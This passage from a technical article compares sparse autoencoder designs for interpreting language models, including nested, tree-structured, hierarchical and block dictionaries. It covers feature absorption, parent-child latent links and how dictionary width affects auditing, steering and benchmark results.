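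Peng and colleagues use a more careful rule, which found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary. They ignore weak firings and require the child to fire at least 100 times. They also adjust the coverage estimate downward, with a larger reduction for smaller samples, and require the result to be at least 0.70. If the parent shares 90 of the child's 100 firings, the adjusted coverage is 0.83; if it shares 900 of 1,000, the adjusted coverage is 0.88. The parent must fire more often than the child, and the child can share no more than half of the parent's firings. The unadjusted coverage must be at least five times the parent's overall firing rate.

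That last condition excludes any parent that fires on more than 20% of inputs, because coverage can't exceed 1. It would not remove the political latent from the invented example, where the time latent fires on only 1% of tokens. Removing the political latent would require ignoring weak firing.

The rule also allows a latent to have several parents. But a link doesn't always mean that one concept is a kind of another. The food hierarchy that Peng and colleagues extracted, for example, includes a latent for the standard "Percent Daily Values" notice on nutrition labels. The latent is useful there because text with this notice is usually about food, but the notice isn't a kind of food. The researchers say their diagrams show which latents fire within the range of others, not a full taxonomy.

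### Checking a family with a trained probe

*Tree SAE* adds a second test based on directions. Let $d_P$ and $d_C$ be the parent's and child's decoder directions, and let $d^*$ be the direction that represents the child's concept in the model's activations, all with length 1. The reconstruction score is

$$S = \min\left(d^* \cdot d_C,\; d^* \cdot d_P\right)$$

The score is high only if both latents help reconstruct the child's concept. In the punctuation example, the activation on a comma is $p + c$, so $d^*$ is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. This direction has a similarity of 0.71 to both $p$ and $c$, so the score is 0.71. If the directions for politics and time are orthogonal, a political latent paired with a time parent scores 0, however often the two latents fire together.

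Nobody knows $d^*$ in advance, and the child's decoder direction is a poor substitute because, in a well-separated family, the child adds only what the parent leaves out, as $c$ does. Among pairs with a coverage of 1, the average similarity between parent and child directions was only 0.044 in one of the paper's own dictionaries and 0.060 in a TopK dictionary, so true parents would look almost as unrelated to the child as false ones.

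The child's encoder doesn't help link the child to its parent either. Let $k = d_P \cdot d_C$. The paper shows that, when $k$ is small, training pushes the child's encoder towards approximately $d_C - k\,d_P$. The dot product of this vector with the parent's direction is $k - k = 0$, because training removes the encoder's response to the part that the parent already covers.

The researchers therefore estimate $d^*$ from the model's activations. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and use its weights as the direction. With this score, the two specific time latents remain good matches for their parent, but the political latent does not. The latent that fires on 20% of tokens also fails the test. When the researchers compare the probes for its ten best-covered children with all the latents in the dictionary, the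 supposed parent ranks only within the top 20,000 of about 24,600.

The reconstruction score can't replace coverage. For the probe trained on a "Monday" latent, the second-best match was a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", and the time latent came third. A catalogue based on the reconstruction score alone would list Monday as a kind of number prefix. The paper uses this case to argue for both tests, since coverage favours a parent broad enough to include the child, and reconstruction favours one related to it in meaning.

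The false families are selected examples, and the paper does not estimate how common they are in published catalogues. The researchers found that in ordinary TopK dictionaries, pairs with higher coverage were generally more likely to pass the reconstruction test. A publisher could therefore reasonably use coverage to find candidates and then check them with probes. Checking only the candidates would save work, because the test needs a separate probe for every child.

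The probe is not an independent measure of meaning, however, because it is trained to predict where the child latent fires. Any exceptions in that latent become part of the "true" concept. The probe's direction also depends on the other text in the sample. For instance, a probe that separates commas from full stops has to rely more on $c$ than on $p$, which weakens the apparent link to punctuation. The publisher still needs a cut-off. In their main comparison, the researchers accept a pair only if both latents are among the five best matches for the probe.

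### Supernodes as families for one prompt

A researcher studying a single answer may not need permanent families. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes how to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the latents active on a chosen prompt affect one another and the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), these graphs partially reveal the steps behind the output. A graph can contain many latents with closely related roles, so researchers combine them by hand into groups called supernodes.

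Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph might include separate latents for Texas, for places in Texas and for Texan institutions. If they all help the model get from Dallas to Austin, the researcher can combine them into one "Texas" supernode. The link means only that the latents seem to have the same function on this prompt. None of them has to be the parent of the others, and their directions don't have to be similar.

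This solves part of the problem of dictionary size. If a wide dictionary has split Texas into ten latents, a researcher can group them into a supernode when the explanation doesn't need that much detail, or keep them separate for a question about Texan law. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes tools for building a simplified graph around a hypothesis about the model and then steering a whole supernode at once. Steering can test whether the group has the expected effect, which none of the family views above does.

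A supernode, or group of latents, made for one prompt may not suit another, and an auditor can't look it up when searching a whole catalogue. The grouping also reflects what the researcher already thinks is happening. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes a more systematic method, which measures how the latents in a graph respond to several related prompts and groups those with matching roles. The groups then depend less on a single prompt, though researchers still set the thresholds for assigning roles by hand.

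Making supernodes by hand is also slow. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to group latents by their descriptions. On automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as those made by people. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Applying it to an existing catalogue would take little extra work, since the descriptions are already there. However, a language model that sees only the descriptions cannot detect that a latent labelled "words starting with S" fails to fire on "short".

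## Training a dictionary with the hierarchy built in

Family views group the latents of a finished dictionary using thresholds that somebody has to set. A dictionary can also learn during training which latents belong together, as part of the rules for when they fire. A catalogue could then list narrower entries under each broad one without a separate matching step.

### A small dictionary for each broad latent

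*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases its hierarchical SAE on research by Park and colleagues into how language models represent categories. According to that research, a category such as "dog" has one direction for whether a dog is involved at all, and a subspace with only a few dimensions in which each breed has its own point. The vector for "corgi" is the sum of the "dog" direction and a vector for what sets corgis apart from other dogs. The punctuation example has the same structure, since the activation on a comma is $p + c$.

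The hierarchical SAE has a top-level dictionary of broad latents, each with its own small dictionary, called an expert. The entries of an expert are sublatents. For one activation $x$, the computation goes as follows:

1. The top-level encoder computes a firing strength $z_j$ for every broad latent and keeps the 32 largest.
2. Each active latent adds its direction $d_j$, multiplied by $z_j$, to the reconstruction.
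3. For each active latent, a matrix $V_j$ reduces the activation to a few numbers (four if the expert has 16 sublatents).
4. The expert keeps only its strongest sublatent and decodes it. A second matrix $U_j$ turns the result $s_j$ back into a full-sized vector, which also goes into the reconstruction.

If $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of active broad latents, the result is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} \big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, s_j(V_j x) \big)$$

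An expert runs only when its latent is active, so the extra level adds very little computation. For a top level of 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per token. The 32 active experts add roughly 0.6 million, less than 2%, although the dictionary gains 262,144 sublatents.

The main part of the loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + 0.1\,\|x - \hat{x}^{high}\|^2$$

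where $\hat{x}^{high}$ uses only the broad latents. Without the second term, a broad latent could serve merely as a switch for its expert. The formula has the same form as a nested loss with two levels and a weight of 0.1 on the coarse one. Smaller terms discourage overlap between broad latents and unnecessary firing.

Muchane and colleagues trained dictionaries on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, produced by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The hierarchical dictionaries reconstructed activations much better than ordinary ones with the same number of top-level latents. They also matched larger ordinary dictionaries with about a quarter of the compute. However, the comparison favours the hierarchical design because it can have up to 64 latents active on a token (32 top-level latents and 32 sublatents), compared with 32 in the ordinary dictionary.

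Absorption was lower in the hierarchical dictionary than in the ordinary one and rose more slowly with width. The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into other languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical dictionary and 3.1 in the ordinary one, so fewer concepts in the hierarchical dictionary had separate latents for each language.

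The evidence on interpretability is mostly examples, because the researchers consider automated label scores misleading for abstract latents. One broad latent responds to marriage, with sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another responds to question words, with sublatents for "What", "Where" and "Who". A catalogue could give each broad latent a page listing its sublatents, but every page would list the same number, regardless of how many common kinds the concept has.

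Letting only one sublatent fire per expert works better for dog breeds than for some of the concepts the dictionary learned. The "airports" latent has sublatents for US airports, the size of an airport and the word "airport". All three can apply to the same token, but only one can fire, so a user may find that the other two are missing where they should apply. Absorption can also still happen at the top level, where nothing prevents a separate broad latent from representing corgis with "dog" merged in.

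Grandien and colleagues tested this design in their study of image models. Parents and children fired together consistently, as the architecture requires, but the children were usually no more specific than their parents, and some had no clear meaning. The researchers concluded that the imposed hierarchy lacked semantic meaning. A dictionary can therefore enforce the firing pattern of a hierarchy without learning a meaningful one. Their dictionary had only 361 broad latents and described whole images, so the finding may not apply to a much larger dictionary for text.

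### Letting a child fire only with its parent

The *Tree SAE* puts broad and narrow latents in one dictionary and divides them into two or four levels. A latent can have one parent from any earlier level, or none. If $f_i(x)$ is the strength that the encoder gives latent $i$, and $\pi(i)$ is its parent, the strength after gating is

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } i \text{ has no parent or } f_{\pi(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

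A comma latent below a punctuation latent therefore can't take over commas from it, because the child can fire only when its parent does. The drawback is that when a parent misses a case, its child misses it too. If each latent in a chain of four detects 90% of the cases it should, and the failures are independent, the last one fires on only about 66% of its cases, because all four have to fire.

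Gating alone would allow a parent that fires at the right times but has nothing to do with the child. The training loss discourages this by measuring the error after each level:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\| x - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t \Big\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the contribution of level $t$. As in nested training, the early levels have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. The table shows the effect on a child's concept of length 1 when the parent and child are at right angles. Alignment is how similar a latent's direction is to the concept's.

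| Parent's alignment | Child's alignment | Final error only | Sum of errors after each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary loss is the same for all three rows. The level-by-level loss is highest when the parent is unrelated to the child and lowest when the parent represents the child's concept by itself. A parent with several different children can't fully represent all of their concepts, so splitting the representation between parent and child, as in the middle row, becomes the better option.

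In a fixed tree, children of a rarely firing parent also get almost no training. The *Tree SAE* method therefore moves latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens. It adds up the training loss on all tokens where each parent fires, then assigns children one at a time to the parent with the most loss per child. If three parents have losses of 90, 40 and 20 and there are five children to place, the first parent gets four, the second gets one and the third gets none. The number of children under a concept thus reflects how much error remains there, which may differ from how many kinds of the concept a reader would recognise.

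Parents must also fire at least once every 50,000 tokens to have children. A latent for a rare behaviour such as deception could fire less often than that and so have no narrower latents under it, however many kinds of deception the model distinguishes.

In a test with four levels, moving silent children brought the share of dead latents (those that no longer fire) close to zero, while 8% of third-level latents stayed dead without it. But the paper still lists dead latents as a main limitation and says the design has more of them than other designs. The two results probably differ because of the training settings. The test used a loss that revives dead latents at every level, while the main dictionaries used it only at the first, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, the method also releases the remaining dead latents from their parents, so part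 of the finished dictionary lies outside the tree.

### Choosing latents one after another

The GPT-2 comparison in *Tree SAE* includes another design for hierarchical concepts, the matching pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, developed. An ordinary encoder computes all firing strengths at once. This one selects the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains:

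$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{j_t}, \qquad j_t = \arg\max_j\, (d_j \cdot r_t)$$

The remainder starts as $r_0 = x$, apart from a bias term. After each step, it is orthogonal to the latent just chosen, which should help the dictionary separate a parent from what its children add.

Costa and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 20 features in a tree. Ordinary dictionaries merged parents into children. Nested dictionaries separated the levels but gave siblings negative similarities that the true features didn't have. The punctuation example suggests why the similarities were negative. If the first latent includes the average of the three marks, the latents for what distinguishes each mark have a similarity of −0.5 to one another. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the siblings unless the siblings were very similar.

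On real activations, however, choosing the best match first can favour absorption. Suppose a dictionary contains both $p$ and the merged comma direction $p + c$, each scaled to length 1. On a comma, the merged latent has a match of 1.41 and the parent has a match of 1. The encoder chooses the merged latent, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the parent does not fire.

### Results on GPT-2 and Gemma

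The *Tree SAE* experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, dictionaries of 24,576 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. The table summarises the results across several sparsity levels.

| Design | Absorption and splitting | Reconstruction | Label scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree SAE | low | better than nested and TopK | high |
| Nested | low | worse than Tree SAE | high |
| TopK | high | worse than Tree SAE | slightly lower at the highest L0 |
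| Matching pursuit | worse than TopK | best | lowest |

The Tree SAE also did best on the paper's own probe test of parent-child pairs. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. But some of the tree's parent-child links failed the test, even though the loss was meant to prevent this.

A later comparison was much less favourable. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, trained several designs on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, including their own, which allows a latent to have several parents. They also included the design that Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, proposed, which trains several dictionaries together with the links between them. A link had to pass three checks:

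- The firing relationship holds on new text.
- The child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide.
- A language model that doesn't know which method produced the link judges that the labels describe a broad concept and a narrower one.

| Dictionary and links | Absorption | Label score | Links passing all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree SAE | 5% | 75% | 19% |
| Nested, tree built after training | 13% | 81% | 22% |
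| Ordinary, links added after training | 51% | 80% | 41% |
| Luo and colleagues | 10% | 80% | 51% |
| Shen and colleagues | 9% | 86% | 70% |

The Tree SAE had the least absorption and the fewest sound links. Links added afterwards to an ordinary dictionary were sound more than twice as often, although that dictionary had ten times as much absorption. A publisher therefore can't infer from a low absorption score that a catalogue's links make sense.

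Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival design, and the first two checks resemble criteria that their method uses to choose links. But training did not use the language model's judgement, and the model accepted only 23% of the Tree SAE's links, compared with 69% of single-parent links in the ordinary dictionary. Some of the gap may come from applying the design to Gemma, for which the *Tree SAE* paper suggests different training settings.

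### One block instead of many latents

Some groups of similar latents don't consist of a parent and its children. Months form a ring in Mistral-7B, and Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents in an existing dictionary that respond to month names. Two directions are enough to describe any point on a ring, but adding more lowers the sparsity penalty. A point halfway between the two directions, at distance 1 from the centre, activates both with strength 0.71, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. A third latent pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to $\lambda$, the same reduction as for the merged comma latent.

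Their subspace-aware autoencoder replaces single latents with blocks. Block $k$ has an encoder $E_k$ that produces several numbers and a decoder $D_k$ with one direction for each. The autoencoder keeps the $s$ blocks with the largest $\|E_k x\|$ and adds up their contributions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in \text{top } s} D_k E_k x$$

Once a block is active, using more of its directions doesn't count further toward the limit on active blocks. A separate penalty on each product $D_k E_k$ shrinks the block's unnecessary dimensions.

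For GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 blocks of six directions each, with 20 blocks active per token. They compared this with TopK, BatchTopK and nested dictionaries that also had 24,576 directions and 120 active latents. The table gives the best result among those three for each measure.

| Measure | Blocks | Best of the other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictive ability preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
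| First-letter absorption, parent silent | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Label score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The loss in predictive ability rises from 0.3% to 1.3%, so the reconstruction penalty is larger than it first appears. Surprisingly, BatchTopK had the best first-letter score of the three other designs. On Gemma, nested dictionaries had far less absorption than BatchTopK, so these nested dictionaries may not show the method at its best.

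The family result also depends on block size. Average absorption in the families rose from 23.9% with six directions per block to 43.4% with two, close to the best of the other designs. The family test scores a block as one unit, so a larger block can include more of a family before anything counts as absorbed.

A catalogue of blocks would present coarse and fine information differently from a tree. For example, one GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own area of the block. Its page could show a map of these areas instead of a list of child features. Activity anywhere in the block means that the text mentions a time, and the position on the map shows which kind.

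Blocks can also be used to steer a model toward or away from a broad concept. Removing a month block from Mistral's activations lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in prompts that called for one. Adding a steering vector from the block to other prompts raised the probability of a month name from 6% to 79% at the higher of two strengths, while control vectors had little effect.

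### Concepts with more than one parent

A tree gives each narrow latent one parent, but a latent for Marie Curie could belong under both scientists and women's names. If the tree places it under scientists, someone browsing women's names won't find it. In a Tree SAE, the latent also can't fire when the scientist latent is inactive, for example in a passage about her childhood. A hierarchical SAE could have a Curie sublatent under each parent, since several experts can run at once, but a customer who steered with only one sublatent might change only part of the concept.

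Some latents in the viewer by Bussmann and colleagues also had several possible parents. Shen and colleagues tested the assumption of a tree, in which each feature has at most one parent, more directly. They created artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could occur only when all its parents did. Neither the Tree SAE nor the design by Luo and colleagues could find any of the two-parent sets, because both allow only one parent per feature. More worryingly, each identified the correct parent for only two of the eight features with one parent, even though the design by Luo and colleagues recovered 23 of the 24 features.

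The paper's own method, AG-SAE, compares complete sets of possible parents for each child feature. It accepts a set only if all the parents usually fire with the child, the set explains the child better than smaller or alternative sets do, and the child still adds something the parents don't. AG-SAE recovered all 24 parent sets in the artificial data.

On Gemma-2-2B, 7,091 latents had at least one parent, and 24% of these had more than one. In a sample, the language model accepted about three quarters of both the single-parent and the multi-parent links, which suggests that discarding the rejected links would hardly change the 24% figure. Another 19,912 latents, 65% of the active dictionary, had neither parents nor children.

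One latent, for references to an appellant in a lawsuit, has three parents, which respond to appeal courts, forms of the word "appeal" and parties in litigation. All three parents fire on 91% of the tokens where the child fires. The child fires on 99% of the tokens where all three parents fire, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent fires. A tree allows each latent only one parent, so it would have to drop two of these links. The best single parent scores 0.25 for how much of the child's contribution it accounts for, compared with 0.55 for all three together.

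The same figures also suggest that the child may not need its own entry. It fires almost exactly where three other latents fire together, so it resembles "blue square", the merged latent that hides its parts. Shen and colleagues report that adding the child to its parents reduces the reconstruction error by about 6% of its starting value, so the child isn't entirely redundant. Whether that justifies a separate entry depends on what the catalogue is for.

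Training can also use a latent's known parents to reverse absorption. If the comma latent's direction is $p + c$ and its parent's is $p$, the method removes $p$ from the comma latent and makes the parent fire more strongly to compensate, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. One such update to a finished dictionary reduced full absorption from 39% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0.

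Some links are faithful to the studied model but unhelpful to a reader. In a dictionary for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" latent with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it. CLIP probably connects them because captions use the same word, but most people would look for billiards under games.

### Quantities without natural divisions

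Dates cause both problems. The date 12 March 1994 belongs under March, under 1994 and under Saturdays, so it has several parents. It also lies on a timeline, where any boundary between entries is partly a choice.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colours along smooth curves or surfaces. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed gradually too. A dictionary can describe such a curve with a few latents that fire together everywhere on it, or tile it with latents that each cover only one stretch.

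In language models, Bhalla and colleagues found an inefficient mixture of the two, with some stretches divided very finely and others covered by several redundant latents. In artificial data, the result depended on how many latents could fire at once. A few latents captured each curve best when that limit was about four, and did worse when it was lower or higher.

Tiling can continue indefinitely because adding latents keeps reducing the error. If only one latent can fire and the latents are evenly spaced around a circle, the worst error is 71% of the radius with four latents, 38% with eight and 13% with 24. Each increase in width produces narrower entries without revealing any new concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that dictionaries may use latents for tiling instead of for rarer features, which would hurt an auditor most.

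A tree could place these entries under a parent called "age", but the children would be overlapping age ranges with boundaries set by training. Steering with one of them may also push the activation off the curve, where the model's response is harder to predict. Blocks suit this kind of concept better because the position within a block can vary continuously. However, a block's axes have no labels, and Dalili and Mahdavi often had to work out their meaning by hand.

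## Whether these designs remove the arbitrary choice or move it

Nested dictionaries, family views and learned hierarchies all let a catalogue offer more than one level of detail. Each also has settings that somebody must choose, such as the prefix lengths or the number of levels in a tree. A sceptic could therefore argue that the arbitrary choice of width still exists in another form. The argument has three premises:

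1. The studied model does not fix the setting that determines grain, meaning how broad or narrow a dictionary's entries are.
2. Every design keeps a setting of this kind.
3. What users find, and what they can change in the model, depends on it.

If all three are true, two careful publishers could study the same model and lead their users to different conclusions without either making a mistake.

### Whether the model fixes the grain

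The theory of atomic features implies that the model determines how finely features are divided, and that dictionary width only determines how many of them fit. Similarly, a short English dictionary leaves out rare words but doesn't define the common ones differently. In embedding models, about 70% of the latents in a medium-sized dictionary persisted at every larger width, which is some evidence for the theory.

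A control experiment also suggests that the model constrains the entries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings and several random starts. With the trained model, a large share of latents reappeared in nearly every run. With the random copy, the share was far smaller, although its latents could still get good label scores. The reproducible entries therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned. But every dictionary here had the same width, so the result can't show which width is right.

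A model may use several levels of a feature hierarchy at once. In the *HiPACE* experiment, adding a parent direction or a child direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same amount, so the result gives no reason to prefer one level. Ages and dates also have no natural boundaries that a dictionary could match.

A publisher could still try to choose the width by a measurable property, such as how many latents reappear after retraining. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this at three widths. The table gives the share of latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs (stable) and in at most 5% (unstable).

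| Model and layer | Stable at 16k / 32k / 65k | Unstable at 16k / 32k / 65k |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% / 36% / 39% | 22% / 16% / 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% / 44% / 43% | 8% / 7% / 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% / 57% / 32% | 6% / 10% / 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% / 55% / 48% | 1% / 1% / 2% |

A rule that maximises the stable share would choose 65k for layer 4 of GPT-2, 16k for layer 7 and 32k for Pythia. A rule that minimises the unstable share would instead choose 65k for layer 7 of GPT-2. A rule that maximises the number of stable latents would also choose 65k for that layer, the widest dictionary, which has about 28,300 stable latents compared with 7,300 at 16k. All three rules sound reasonable, so the publisher would have to choose between them.

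The model seems to rule out many possible dictionaries but still leaves more than one. It probably constrains the choice most for common concepts with clear boundaries, and least for rare concepts and continuous quantities.

### What each design leaves open

The table lists the main settings that remain in each design. The last column covers settings that a publisher or user can change without training another dictionary.

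| Design | Chosen before training | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One wide dictionary | width; sparsity | nothing that changes the entries |
| Several sizes side by side | list of widths; sparsity of each | which size to open |
| Nested dictionary | full width; sparsity; prefix lengths; weight of each prefix's error | which prefix to read |
| Family view | settings of the underlying dictionaries | link rule; threshold; minimum firing strength; one parent or several |
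| Learned hierarchy | number of levels; size of each level or expert; sparsity; weight of the coarse errors | which links to show |
| Blocks | number of blocks; directions per block; active blocks | how to divide a block into named areas |

Some designs remove a setting. For example, Wang and colleagues make every latent the end of a prefix, so nobody has to choose a short list of prefix lengths. But someone still has to choose the full width and how much each prefix's error should count. The indirect measure in *Sparse but Wrong* may let a publisher choose the sparsity from the data. A similar measure for grain would refute the second premise, but the comparison of widths above suggests that reproducibility can't serve as that measure.

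An arbitrary setting is also less of a problem if changing it has little effect. Chanin tested this by training nested dictionaries with four different numbers of levels, using three random starts for each. The differences between the four versions clearly exceeded the noise on only seven of 34 benchmark measures, four of which were for reconstruction. On several others, including single-latent probing, a different version scored best for each random start.

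This could mean that the number of levels hardly matters, or that the benchmarks are too noisy to show its effect. The earlier ablations of nested dictionaries support the second explanation, at least for larger changes, since using three groups instead of five made absorption worse. Either way, a publisher who runs each benchmark once can't use the scores to choose between similar designs.

### Four tests of a usable grain

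An arbitrary setting does little harm if the resulting entries work. For a given concept, a catalogue has a usable grain if it passes four tests:

- **Finding:** a user who searches for the concept finds an entry for it.
- **Coverage:** the entry fires on all the cases that its label describes.
- **Control:** acting on the entry changes the concept and little else.
- **Retraining:** another training run produces a matching entry.

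The tests apply to individual concepts, because the same dictionary may have a usable level of detail for punctuation but not for deception. Different users also need different tests. An auditor depends on coverage, whereas a customer who wants to steer the model cares more about control.

Existing measures come close to each test. Single-latent probing is the closest to the finding test, but it picks the latent using labelled examples, which someone typing a word into a search box doesn't have. The absorption score and sensitivity each measure part of coverage. Matching latents between runs covers the retraining test.

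To measure control, *SAEBench* includes a test called RAVEL, which replaces some of the latent values for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan but that its language is still French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The test first trains a procedure to choose which latents to swap, so it too has more help than a person reading labels would have.

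### One audit query in four designs

Suppose an auditor wants to find every female name in a collection of children's stories. The stories contain 1,000 such tokens, and 200 of them are "Lily". The counts are invented, but the problem is the one Nabeshima found.

In a single wide dictionary, an auditor finds an entry labelled "female names". It fires on 800 of the 1,000 female-name tokens but never on "Lily", so its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 80%.

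The same catalogue might offer a narrower dictionary with an entry for female words in general. That entry fires on all 1,000 names, but also on 1,500 other tokens such as "she" and "girl". In a nested dictionary, the broad entry fires on 980 of the names, because nested training removes most hidden exceptions but not all.

A family view lists "female names" with two children, the Lily latent and a flower latent that the link rule included by mistake. The flower latent fires on 250 tokens, none of them names.

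| What the auditor uses | Names found | False alarms | Recall | False alarms as a share of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad entry, one wide dictionary | 800 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Broader entry, separate narrow dictionary | 1,000 | 1,500 | 100% | 60% |
| Broad entry, nested dictionary | 980 | 0 | 98% | 0% |
| Family with one false child | 1,000 | 250 | 100% | 20% |

For an audit, a visible false alarm is usually less harmful than a hidden omission. The single wide dictionary has no false alarms, but it gives the auditor no sign that 200 names are missing. The family's mistake is easier to notice because a random sample of 50 results would contain about ten flowers, and the auditor could then remove the child feature that produced them.

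False alarms do more harm when the concept is rare. Suppose the collection contained only ten real cases, two of them absorbed. The wide dictionary's entry would find eight and the family would find all ten, but if the false child still fired on 250 tokens, 96% of the family's results would be wrong.

In the same example, each design's answer depends on its setting. Suppose the link rule gives the Lily latent a score of 0.81 and the flower latent a score of 0.72. With a threshold of 0.6, the family contains both. With 0.75, it contains only the Lily latent, and the search is perfect. With 0.85, it contains neither, and recall falls back to 80%. The nested dictionary's result depends on a prefix boundary between the broad latent and the Lily latent.

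Steering has the same problem. Switching off the broad entry in the wide dictionary would leave "Lily" largely unaffected, while switching off the whole family would also suppress flowers.

### How much width changes results on real tasks

The audit example assumes that the setting matters. *SAEBench* provides some of the best evidence on this by comparing dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents in seven designs. As width increased, reconstructions generally preserved more of the model's predictions, and labels predicted more accurately when latents would fire. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in nested dictionaries. Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents showed the same three trends.

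The 4,000- to 65,000-latent dictionaries were all trained on the same amount of text, so the wider ones had less text per latent. Undertraining might explain some of the absorption, but Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found some evidence against this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and more data did not consistently reduce absorption.

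Width seems to matter much less for probing. *SAEBench* found little difference between widths. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, covers a wider range, comparing twelve dictionaries with 32,768 to 524,288 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The benchmark used up to five latents for each of 113 classification tasks and measured performance by AUC, where chance is 0.5.

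| Width | Lowest and highest score | Average over four training lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.784 to 0.786 | 0.785 |
| 131,072 | 0.778 to 0.792 | 0.786 |
| 524,288 | 0.775 to 0.781 | 0.778 |

The scores hardly change over a 16-fold range of widths. All twelve lie within 0.017 of one another, and the benchmark can't reliably detect differences below 0.028. A classifier that used the whole activation scored 0.926. Relying on a few latents lowered the score by about eight times the spread between dictionaries.

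This is the best evidence against the third premise, but it comes from one layer of one model, and an average can hide opposite changes on individual tasks. Leask and colleagues tested eight datasets separately and found that the effect of width differed between them. The benchmark also selects the most useful latents afresh for each dictionary. If "female names" no longer covers Lily, the classifier can add the Lily latent or use a different one, but a catalogue user who has already chosen an entry by its label doesn't get that correction.

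The same twelve dictionaries differed greatly in their reconstruction error on tokens at the start of a sequence. These tokens have unusually large activations, and the researchers had excluded them from training. The error on them was between 8 and 5,508 times the error on ordinary tokens, and this ratio tended to rise with both width and training length. These dictionaries used a low-precision training method that makes such errors worse, but even with full precision, the ratio rose from 2.8 to 17 when the width increased from 32,768 to 131,072. Few people will search a catalogue for start-of-sequence tokens, but the result shows that width can have a large effect even when the probing score stays flat.

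The closest comparison for steering is the unlearning test in *SAEBench*. It finds latents that fire on biology text but rarely on other text, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. Ideally, this lowers the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology while preserving at least 99% of its accuracy on subjects such as history and geography. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the layer mattered a great deal. At the last layer tested in each model, the score was close to zero at every width. A customer might therefore gain more by changing the layer than by changing the width.

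All these comparisons use automated tasks. The most direct test of the third premise would be to give people the same audit with catalogues of different grain and compare what they find, and none of the comparisons did this. For now, the evidence supports the premise for the coverage of individual entries, but supports it much less when users have labelled examples and can pick whichever latents work best.

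### Problems that changing the grain does not solve

Choosing a grain matters only if the dictionary's entries mean something. Korznikov and colleagues raise doubts about whether they do by testing dictionaries whose directions stay random or close to random. On single-latent probing, these dictionaries scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. At one sparsity level, a dictionary with completely random directions and the trained one both scored 0.70.

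The researchers suggest that size alone can raise this score, since some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. This also affects comparisons between widths, because a wider dictionary has more chances of such a match, which could hide a decline in the quality of its entries. They describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

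The retraining test should expose random dictionaries that pass the others. Their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If two runs draw that many directions evenly at random, the best match for a typical direction has a similarity of only about 0.1, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. The near-random dictionaries should fail too. Each of their directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. At that limit, a direction is 0.8 times its start plus 0.6 times a learned part. If two runs learned exactly the same part from starts at right angles, the similarity would be

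$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

which is still well below the threshold.

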